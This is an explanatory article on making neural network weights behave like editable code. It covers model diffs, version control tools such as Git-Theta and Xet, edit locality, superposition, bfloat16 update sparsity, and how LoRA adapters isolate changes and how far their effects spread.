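# Bringing software engineering properties such as modularity and diffing to neural network weights

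## What would it mean for a trained model to behave like editable code?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An element that computes one such sum is called a unit, or neuron, and the values that units produce are called activations. Activations differ from input to input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits the model.

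Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a little that way. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Engineers save the weights at intervals in a file called a checkpoint. Most users take someone else's checkpoint, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own data instead of training from scratch. Subtracting each of the base model's weights from its fine-tuned counterpart gives the weight difference, a complete record of what fine-tuning did to the file.

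That record is complete but almost unreadable. A programmer who wants to update the tax rate in a payroll program looks for the line that holds the old rate, but a checkpoint has no such line. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a page from a research group that works on modular networks, describes a trained network as "one dense block of weights". Taking the properties that programmers rely on one at a time can make the comparison with software more exact.

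| Property | In source code | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Module with an interface | A part that the rest of the program uses only through declared inputs and outputs | A sub-network or set of extra weights that someone can train, swap or remove while the rest stays fixed |
| Diff | A readable list of the lines that differ between two versions | The weight difference, with an account of what it does to behaviour |
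| Merge | One version that contains two people's changes, with a warning where they conflict | One set of weights that shows the effects of both changes, with a similar warning |
| Test | An automatic check that runs on every proposed change | A score on fixed inputs, with a threshold for what is acceptable |
| Rollback | A return to an earlier version, or the removal of one change | An earlier checkpoint, or the removal of one change while later ones stay |

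Some code operations, such as diffing and reverting, are easy to apply to whole checkpoints. Anyone who has kept both checkpoints can subtract one from the other, and loading the old one undoes every change since. More selective changes are harder. For example, it is hard to undo only the third of ten rounds of fine-tuning, because the fourth round started from weights that the third had already changed.

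### Raffel's programme

*A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (Raffel, December 2021) was an early statement of the whole goal. Raffel objected that small teams inside rich companies produce most of the popular pre-trained models, and that the models then stay frozen until something better replaces them. If Python had stayed frozen after its first release, it would lack Unicode, sets and thousands of bug fixes, many of them from volunteers. Raffel wanted a distributed community to maintain models in the same way, and broke the problem into five parts.

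Updates have to be small enough to send easily. Gradient descent typically changes every weight at every step, so sending an update means sending the entire model. Raffel pointed to earlier work in which updating as few as 0.5% of the weights, chosen by how strongly each one affects the output, worked about as well as full training. Adapters, which are small sub-networks added to a model, were another candidate for keeping updates small.

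Contributors' updates have to be merged. Simply averaging them was a strong baseline, though it can do badly when the contributors trained on different kinds of data. Two people who each changed a different adapter would have no conflict to resolve.

Maintainers also need a way to vet each proposed change, but the computation required is a serious obstacle. The usual test of a pre-trained model is to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks, for hundreds or thousands of training steps each. For versions, Raffel borrowed the software convention of three numbers. A patch release would alter some weights and guarantee no significant loss on supported tasks; a minor release might change the architecture but keep most of the weights; a major release could replace the model outright. Backward compatibility would mean that the model still accepts the same kinds of input and still performs the tasks it used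 to support. Raffel's last proposal was modularity, in which users would attach modules to a core language model, for example to add a new language, and each module would specify which versions of the core it works with.

The essay ends with an invented model called CLAMP. Two groups train it further in parallel, and the maintainers merge their updates into version 1.0.1. Another group finds that language models struggle with English by non-native speakers and contributes a test for it. Later someone proposes a compressed CLAMP, but the maintainers reject it because it does worse on that test. The story is meant to be encouraging, but it also shows how much depends on the test suite, since without that test the maintainers would have released the damaged version. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a shorter version of the essay, cites Christian Kästner, who has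 written on testing such systems, in conceding a related difficulty: there is often no specification against which a model could be "correct", so the question is whether it is "acceptable".

Five years on, parts of the programme exist. Git-Theta extends the version-control program Git to model files, and several groups have built modular architectures. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vendors ship safety fixes between major releases as a short learned prefix to the model's input, which adds 0.003% to LLaMA-2's parameter count. Common practice has changed less. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) still describes models as separate artefacts that developers train independently and replace when improved versions appear. For models that users reach over the internet, the complaint has almost reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye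 and Li, 2026) observes that providers now change these models continuously without changing the version label, which breaks applications built on them. It proposes that customers write down what the model may and may not do, test for it by category of risk, and block any update that fails.

### Precise, local and verifiable

A programmer's claim that a fix works has several parts, and for a model it helps to measure them separately. A change is precise if it produces the intended behaviour, including on new and reworded inputs. It is local if it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. It is verifiable if someone who did not make the change can check what it did and did not do.

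Precision is the easiest to measure. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a method for editing facts in language models one after another, uses two standard scores. Reliability is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit. Generalization is the same share on rephrasings of that prompt. A model that passes on reliability but fails on generalization has memorised the prompt's wording. Rephrasing is too weak a check for an ability such as multiplication, which has to be tested on problems that weren't used to make the change.

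Locality is harder to measure, because "unrelated behaviour" covers nearly everything the model does. The better test is to compare the model's answers on other subjects before and after the edit, with no answer key. Marking the changed model's answers against a key shows little about what the edit disturbed, because the model may have disagreed with the key already. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from a standard locality test. Its answers agreed with the key on only about 33% of them, and even within that third, a strict word-for-word score was 0.5%.

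KL divergence is the usual way to make it. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the original model gives token w the probability P(w) and the changed model gives it Q(w), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / Q(w) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it as a measure of an edit's side effects because earlier scores looked at only two tokens, the correct answer and the newly inserted one. Suppose that on some neighbouring question the original model gives the correct word 0.6, the inserted word 0.1 and a third word 0.3, and that after the edit the figures are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The correct word still beats the inserted one, so a score that checks only for this reports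 no harm, although the model now prefers a wrong answer. The KL divergence is about 0.41, plainly not zero.

The result still depends on which texts the tester runs, and an average over many texts can hide a large shift on a few. Careful evaluations therefore include tests that range from closely related to the edit to unrelated. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on stopping models from reciting memorised text, checks other contexts that call for the same words, KL divergence on random contexts, and scores on unrelated benchmarks. The benchmarks are the least sensitive of these tests, but they do detect when a model has become worse overall.

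No single number measures verifiability, but at a minimum an outsider needs both versions of the model, or at least access to run them, and tests that whoever made the change could not tune against. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) measured all three properties together on weights written by an AI agent, with a sealed test on unseen problems, a KL divergence of exactly 0 over 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and hashed, revertible patches checked by a frozen evaluation program. Few model changes come with comparable evidence. Certifying that an update stayed within a scope declared beforehand has only recently become a research topic, as in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026).

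### Why ordinary weights resist

Engineers ran into the problem well before large language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses many input variables and the distribution of one of them shifts, retraining may alter the weights on all the others. Changes to learning settings, data selection and nearly anything else an engineer might adjust can have similarly wide effects. Strict boundaries between parts are difficult to enforce, they argued, because people use machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write down the desired behaviour. The paper is about maintaining whole production systems, particularly retraining them, but the same entanglement exists even in a single unit with two weights.

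Let the unit multiply its two inputs by its two weights and add the results, with no non-linear step. Input A is (1, 0.6) and input B is (0.6, 1). Someone wants the output on A to rise by exactly 1 and would like to disturb the weights as little as possible. The smallest change that does this points along A itself, since any sideways component would make the change larger without moving the output on A. Its size follows from the squared length of A, which is 1² + 0.6² = 1.36, so the change is A/1.36, or roughly (0.74, 0.44). On B the output then rises by the overlap of the two inputs divided by the same number:

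(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / 1.36 = 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88.

The edit was meant to change only the output on A, but the output on B changed by 88% as much. If B had been orthogonal to A, for example (0.6, −1), the overlap would have been zero and B's output would not have changed.

The change (1.56, −0.94) raises the output on A by 1 and leaves the output on B unchanged. But it is more than twice as large as the first change, and meeting these two requirements determines both weights, which leaves no freedom to protect a third input. On (1, 0), for example, the output now rises by 1.56, where the first change would have raised it by 0.74. A unit with n weights can keep its output unchanged on at most n − 1 independent inputs during an edit, and a language model has far more behaviours to protect than any one of its units has weights.

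The same arithmetic applies to training large models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng et al., 2026) starts from the standard approximation for one small training step, in which learning one token changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. A gradient lists how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects the result. For the single unit above, the gradient is just the input, so the inner product is the overlap of A and B. The paper distinguishes two ways these changes destroy old behaviour. In "collision", one or a few updates conflict strongly with something the model already does. In "erosion", many weak conflicts add up. A test run after each update should detect a collision, but it could miss erosion because each change may be too small to cross the test's threshold.

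A space holds only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions. Networks appear to represent many more features than that, a feature being some property of the input such as "is written in French", so the features' directions have to overlap. This is called superposition. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), training packed five features into two dimensions. This worked because the features were sparse. When few features are present at once, they seldom interfere, and a ReLU filters out most of the interference that remains. A network can therefore run well with overlapping features, but editing one of them also changes the others that overlap with it. Neurons may be unsuitable as modules even without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron can respond to several features whose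 directions are orthogonal, because those directions may not line up with individual neurons.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured overlap in real models using a coefficient derived from the formula behind several popular fact-editing methods. The coefficient corresponds to the 0.88 above, with a correction for how activations tend to vary together, and an edit's side effect on another fact is proportional to it. They computed it for 128 items in each of eleven language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and found non-zero overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, which suggests that a single edit usually does little harm but that the harm builds up over many. However, in the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky overlapped by more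 than 0.95, and in one of them, GPT-J, by 1.00. By their account, an edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's.

Diffs and merges face an obstacle unrelated to overlap, which is that the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, replacing the layer's weights W₁ with PW₁ and the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives the same output for every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated in *Git Re-Basin* that a plain network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

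Source code has a mild form of this problem, since moving a function to another place in a file produces a long diff but no change in behaviour. In networks, the problem is normal. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) notes that separate training runs end with different weights and similar performance. Subtracting one such model from another compares unit 7 in one with an unrelated unit 7 in the other, and averaging them mixes the two. Copies fine-tuned from the same base model largely avoid this because they inherit its ordering of units, so a number-by-number comparison at least matches corresponding weights.

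## Can model files be versioned, compared and rolled back like source files?

Git records a project as a series of snapshots called commits. Each commit stores a new copy of any file that has changed and points to the existing copy of any file that hasn't. This suits source code, which consists of many small files, but a checkpoint runs to gigabytes, and changing a single weight makes Git store the whole file again. Git LFS, the usual extension for large files, keeps the file contents on a separate server and leaves a short text pointer in Git. It still stores a complete copy of every version, and it can report only that two versions differ. If two people have changed the model, they must merge their versions some other way.

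### Git-Theta

*Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git to track changes within a model's checkpoint file. Raffel, whose essay had called for this kind of collaboration, is a co-author. A checkpoint is a collection of named arrays of numbers (tensors), such as one layer's weight matrix. Git-Theta treats each tensor as a "parameter group" with its own history.

When a user adds a checkpoint, Git-Theta splits it into groups of parameters and compares each group with its previous version. A different shape or number format means that the group has changed. Otherwise, Git-Theta compares locality-sensitive hashes, which are short fingerprints that tend to be the same for nearly equal arrays. An ordinary hash would mark many groups as changed when they had not meaningfully changed, because it changes completely if one bit changes, and the same calculation on two machines can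 differ in its last bits. If the Euclidean distance between two versions of a group is less than 10⁻⁸, their locality-sensitive hashes match with a probability of at least 99%. If the distance is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, Git-Theta compares the numbers themselves.

For each group of weights that changed, Git-Theta stores only the data needed to describe the change. A dense update stores every new value. A sparse update stores the positions and values of the weights that changed, and a low-rank update stores two thin matrices whose product is the weight difference, as LoRA adapters do. Git tracks only a text file that lists the groups with their shapes, hashes and update types. To restore a version, Git-Theta reads this file and rebuilds each group, going as far back through the history as needed when an update depends on earlier values.

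For a model file, the diff command lists the parameter groups that were added, removed or modified, instead of showing a line-by-line comparison as it does for source code. If two branches have changed the same group, a menu lets the user keep either branch's version, restore the version from their common ancestor, or average the two branches' versions.

Kandpal and colleagues tried this on T0 3B, a language model with three billion weights. They first trained it with LoRA on CB, a small dataset about whether one statement follows from another. Next they fine-tuned all the weights on a similar dataset, RTE, in one branch and on a third dataset, ANLI, in the main branch. They merged the branches by averaging their weights, which improved the score on RTE. Then they deleted some vocabulary entries that the model no longer needed.

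| Commit | Git LFS | Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB |
| LoRA training on CB | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Full fine-tuning on RTE | 11.4 GB | 10.62 GB |
| Full fine-tuning on ANLI | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB |
| Merge by averaging | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Deletion of unused entries | 11.4 GB | almost nothing |

The paper reports totals of 57.0 GB for Git LFS and 41.5 GB for Git-Theta, although six copies of 11.4 GB would take 68.4 GB. Most of the saving comes from two commits. Git-Theta saved less than a tenth of the space when training had changed every weight, and that saving came from compression. It was also slower, taking over 14 minutes to add the original model, while Git LFS took under two and a half.

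It is unclear whether anyone still maintains Git-Theta. Safety CLI's 2025 package listing, *Git-theta*, gives the latest version as 0.2.0, which added support for safetensors, a common file format for weights. The largest public collection of models uses a different approach.

### Compressed differences on model hubs

That collection belongs to the company Hugging Face, which began moving it from Git LFS to a storage system called Xet in 2025. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes had moved within six months. Xet cuts each file into chunks of about 64 KB and stores each distinct chunk once. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* explains that the content determines where a chunk ends, so inserting something early in a file doesn't shift all the later boundaries. But a chunk holds about 32,000 weights at two bytes each,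 and changing any one of them means storing the whole chunk again. The method therefore saves a lot of storage when someone replaces one layer, but little when fine-tuning has altered weights throughout the model.

Delta compression handles the second case better. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) line up a fine-tuned model with its base and apply XOR, which writes 0 wherever two bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. Two nearly equal numbers usually share their sign, exponent and leading digits, so the result is mostly zeros and compresses well. Combined with the removal of duplicate tensors, this cut the storage for 1,742 models by 49.5%. The method is lossless, which was necessary because Hugging Face had told the researchers that it would not accept lossy storage of models.

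The method requires a known base model to compare with, but uploaders often don't name one. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, checked all 2.75 million model repositories on the hub in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model for only 25.8%. Their system ignores declared ancestry and searches for a similar stored tensor for each tensor in a model. On 2,890 models it reduced storage by 70.5%, compared with 53.4% for the earlier system. For four randomly chosen tensors in one Qwen model, the best matches came from four different models. The stored differences therefore save space but are of little use as a history, because they no longer correspond to changes anyone made to the model.

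Sending only the differences between consecutive versions can reduce the data transferred during training. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, one set of machines often updates the weights and sends them to another set, which generates text with the latest version. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes software that sends only the changed values between full snapshots, which it sends every ten transfers by default. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, this reduced each transfer from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. A new machine can fetch the latest snapshot and apply the changes made since, much as Git-Theta rebuilds a version. The files are stored in a "bucket", which has no version history. When it introduced buckets, Hugging Face (2026) wrote that Git starts to feel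 like "the wrong abstraction" for intermediate files that change often and rarely need version control.

### Edits as scripts

A stored difference records the result of an edit but not the instructions that produced it. Researchers who rename layers, convert number formats or subtract one model from another usually write a short one-off program, and if it selects the wrong tensors, it can damage the model without causing an error. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) replaces such programs with a plan, which is a text file that specifies the input checkpoint, the operations in order and the output. Plans can select tensors by matching a pattern against their names, so one line can halve every attention weight in a model.

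The same plan also contains checks. An "assert" step stops the run if, for example, a tensor has the wrong shape or still exists after it should have been deleted. A "diff" step compares the result with a reference checkpoint and lists the tensors that are missing or different. The researchers wrote one test sequence in 100 lines as a plan and 421 lines as equivalent Python. The tool can also export the sequence of operations it ran during interactive editing, so that another person can repeat them on the same starting file.

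They also applied a series of operations to a model, reversed them, and compared the restored model with the original on 50 prompts. The most likely next token was the same every time. This supports the claim that the tool does what the plan specifies, but it isn't evidence that any particular edit is good. Some operations also can't be reversed exactly. In bfloat16, the two-byte number format common for language models, adding 1 to a weight of 0.001 gives 1, because the format rounds 1.001 to 1. Subtracting 1 then gives 0 instead of 0.001. Keeping the original file is a more dependable way to undo changes.

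### What a numerical diff shows

The simplest statistic for comparing two checkpoints is the size of the differences between their weights. Wang and colleagues subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from three models fine-tuned from it, and each time the differences formed a narrow bell curve around zero. The curve was much wider for models from the separately trained Mistral family. The size of the differences can therefore reveal an undocumented relationship between two models. Subtracting unrelated models shows little beyond the fact that they are unrelated, because their units are in different orders.

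One can also count the changed weights and see where they are. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

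The few changes were spread across nearly every weight matrix in similar proportions, and the differences had almost full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can act on, and a LoRA update has a low rank by design. Even a sparse difference can have high rank. For example, changing every weight on the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and no others changes one weight in 4,096, but the difference has full rank.

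Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched the originals on 94.0% and 90.5% of weights and scored at least as well on the tests. They attributed the small share of changed weights mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO, a preference-training method, left only about 7% unchanged when used on unfamiliar text.

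### How much of the sparsity is rounding

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the test used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable for bfloat16, because the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Testing for exact equality on a partly newer set of models, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but in many models the share is well below what the first paper suggested.

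The gaps also mean that an update can leave a weight unchanged. Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update smaller than about 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. The usual training algorithm, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003, about a twentieth of what is needed to change such a weight.

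Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet each step left about 99% of the bfloat16 values unchanged. Standard training software preserves the small updates in a master copy of the weights. This copy is in float32, a four-byte format with much finer spacing, so the updates add up until some weights reach the next bfloat16 value. A comparison over a whole training run therefore finds many more changes than a comparison over one step.

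*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, a 2026 paper on models that control robots, found that without a master copy, rounding erased 79% to 99% of updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at least 96% at 10⁻⁵. A sparse diff can therefore be a sign that most of the training did not take effect.

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible. Most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite Shenfeld and colleagues for the same result with float32 storage. But they argue that rounding is not the whole cause, because the changes fall in similar places from run to run. They compared five models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. Of the weights that either of two runs changed in one layer, both runs changed about 58%, compared with roughly 43% expected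 by chance. When they rotated a layer's weights without changing the model's function, the overlap fell to chance.

This is good evidence that the base model influences where visible changes appear. It is weaker evidence for distinguishing between the two explanations, because small weights have finer spacing and so register small updates more easily, and a rotation also changes which weights are small. Under either explanation, a weight that appears unchanged in a bfloat16 diff has often moved by less than the file can record. A 90% sparse difference is not evidence that the edit had only a local effect on behaviour.

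### What a hash and a stored difference guarantee

Version control can guarantee the integrity of model files as strongly as that of source files. TensorDex computes a 128-bit hash of each tensor's exact bytes on upload and checks the rebuilt tensor against it on retrieval, so accidental corruption is very unlikely to go undetected. The hash is not cryptographic, so it does not protect against deliberate tampering. Git-Theta gives a weaker guarantee because its locality-sensitive hash is designed to tolerate small differences. Kandpal and colleagues warn that a change too small to alter the hash could still alter the model's predictions.

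Exact rollback also depends on how the difference is stored. Adding an arithmetic difference to the old weight may not give exactly the new weight because of rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky avoid this by sending the new values themselves, so the receiving machine ends up with identical bits. Such a patch works in only one direction, so going back requires the old values from an earlier snapshot or a second patch. An XOR difference works in both directions, since applying it to either the base or the fine-tuned model gives the other.

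*Delta Weight Sync*, from the reinforcement learning library verl, describes a test in which a change to a model's weights was sent as a patch and then reverted with a second patch. With the software set to pick the most likely token each time, the restored model produced byte-identical text on every prompt. Outputs can still differ slightly on different hardware, even when the weights are identical.

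None of this shows a maintainer how a change affects the model's behavior. If a contributor submits a new checkpoint, Git-Theta can list the matrices that differ, and further arithmetic can give the size and rank of each difference, but these figures could be the same whether the model has become better at algebra or has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Barmina and colleagues describe a similar limit of their own diff, which can confirm that an edit matches a reference edit but doesn't measure the quality of the resulting model. Someone has to run both versions to find out which answers have changed, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that a complete check would in the worst case mean running them on every input the model might receive.

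## Does an adapter keep a change separate from the rest of the model?

An adapter stores a change to a model in a separate file. Training leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a small set of extra weights, which software can load or leave out. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced.

### How LoRA works

A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers, x, into a list of d numbers, Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so the weight difference is another d × k matrix. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank difference, meaning one that acts along a few independent directions. Any matrix of rank r or less is the product of two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. LoRA trains these two instead of the full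 difference:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

For each input x, the layer computes Wx + (α/r)B(Ax), where the user chooses the rank r and the constant α. A condenses the input into r numbers, and B turns them into an adjustment to the output. Because α is divided by r, a learning rate that works at one rank works roughly as well at another. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model is at first identical to the base.

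A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. For GPT-3, whose checkpoint is 350 GB, Hu and colleagues produced adapters of about 35 MB by using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix. Storing a hundred customised versions would then take about 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

How large an adapter needs to be depends on how much there is to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B, trained on programming problems, solved about 50% of a test set after full fine-tuning and 36% with a rank-16 adapter. At rank 256 the gap closed. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if it covers every layer and has enough capacity for the data. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a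 rank-1 adapter was enough. The lab's explanation is that each attempt at a problem supplies about one bit of information (whether the answer was right), so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million weights in which to store them.

### Unloading an adapter and folding it in

W doesn't change while the adapter stays in its own file. Unloading the adapter means skipping the second term of the formula, which leaves the original base model, bit for bit. This is a more selective rollback than restoring an old checkpoint, because it doesn't affect other adapters for the same base. One server can also hold a single copy of the base and apply a different adapter to each user's request.

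The extra term requires some computation, so engineers often fold the adapter in by calculating W′ once and storing it in place of W. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W. This is true with exact arithmetic, but bfloat16 rounding can leave slightly different weights. Rounding during folding can also erase the adapter's smallest changes, so the folded model can differ slightly from the one the developer tested.

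Both practices are in use today. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software for training large models. For language models, the software keeps adapters in 16-bit precision alongside an 8-bit copy of the base model. Its image-generation branch merges each adapter into the weights when it arrives.

### A loaded adapter acts on every input

An adapter is stored separately from the rest of the model, but it can still affect inputs unrelated to the task it was trained for, because the formula applies it to every input. It leaves a layer's output unchanged only if B(Ax) is zero, which is unlikely because inputs overlap. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has A = (1, 0.6), matching the first input in the earlier single-unit example. Then Ax is 1.36 for that input and 1.2 for the second input, (0.6, 1), so the second input receives 88% of the adjustment the first receives, the same share as when the weights were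 edited directly.

In real layers, an adapter ignores many more input directions. With 4,096 inputs and rank 16, A maps a 4,080-dimensional space to zero. *LoRAtorio* (2025), which combines adapters for image generators, argues from this that an adapter has a negligible effect on inputs unlike its training data. That may often hold for images in an unfamiliar style, but training does not enforce it, and measurements on language models show substantial side effects.

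Researchers usually measure these effects as forgetting, the drop in scores on tasks outside the new training data. Biderman and colleagues averaged scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After instruction training on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. The rank-64 adapter also learned less about programming, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less. After training on maths, the advantage almost disappeared, with the rank-256 adapter scoring 0.567 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.559.

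In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a list of directions ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions almost unchanged. LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues named intruder dimensions. In one set of runs, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the amount of forgetting.

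They then tested whether the intruders caused the forgetting. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on the maths test fell by 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that much of the forgetting was unnecessary for learning the task, at least in the models they examined.

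Merging adapters one after another removed LoRA's advantage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruders, and the model lost earlier abilities faster than under full fine-tuning. The researchers recommend keeping the adapters separate.

Results since then disagree about whether LoRA protects old behaviour at all:

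- In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, another small model, learned several tasks in turn and forgot 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. Its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%.
- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B after they had learned almost the same number of new answers. On medical questions, LoRA lost 286 old answers and full fine-tuning 264. On general-knowledge questions the figures were 176 and 188.
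- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. Scores outside the new domain fell by 6.0 points on average, compared with 1.9 or 4.7 for full fine-tuning, depending on the training data.
- *GAIN* (2026) trained Mistral-7B with LoRA on eight kinds of text in turn. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the first kind was 31% below the original model's after the first round and 44% above it after the eighth.

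Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in learning rate and in how much each model learned. Shuttleworth and colleagues made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning just by raising the learning rate. There may also be a theoretical reason to expect similar side effects from the two methods. Thinking Machines Lab points out that when LoRA covers all layers, the inner products between different examples' gradients are about the same as in full fine-tuning. In the approximation Ren and colleagues used, those inner products determine how far learning one thing changes another. If both hold, an adapter should disturb other behaviour about as much as full fine-tuning does, at least early in training.

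Developers can train an adapter to preserve more of the model's earlier abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes that matter for those abilities and recovers about four percentage points of lost accuracy, though stronger penalties slow or reduce learning. A simpler safeguard is to load the adapter only for requests that need it. All other requests then go to the unmodified base model, so developers need to test for side effects only on the adapter's own task.

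### An adapter depends on one version of its base

An adapter depends on one particular base model, because training fitted A and B to that model's activations. This dependency is stricter than that of a software package, which can list the library versions it works with.

Apple's phones and computers include a language model that app developers could customise with LoRA. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* requires an app that supports several versions of the operating system to have a separate adapter, of about 160 MB, trained with each version of the toolkit. According to a developer's post on Apple's forum in August 2025, the system compared a signature in the adapter file with the installed model and refused to load the adapter if they didn't match. The last toolkit, 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 of the operating systems. When a developer asked for a replacement in the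 forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27".

An adapter may load on a new version of its base model but work less well there, so a loading error is often safer than a successful load. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on Qwen3-4B to predict how 19 individual users would tag films, then copied each adapter to a later release with the same architecture. Every adapter loaded without an error, but average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

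The full weight differences from fine-tuning sometimes transfer better. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base, with no further training.

| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.1 base | Base plus the 3.0 difference | Official Llama 3.1 Instruct |
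|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
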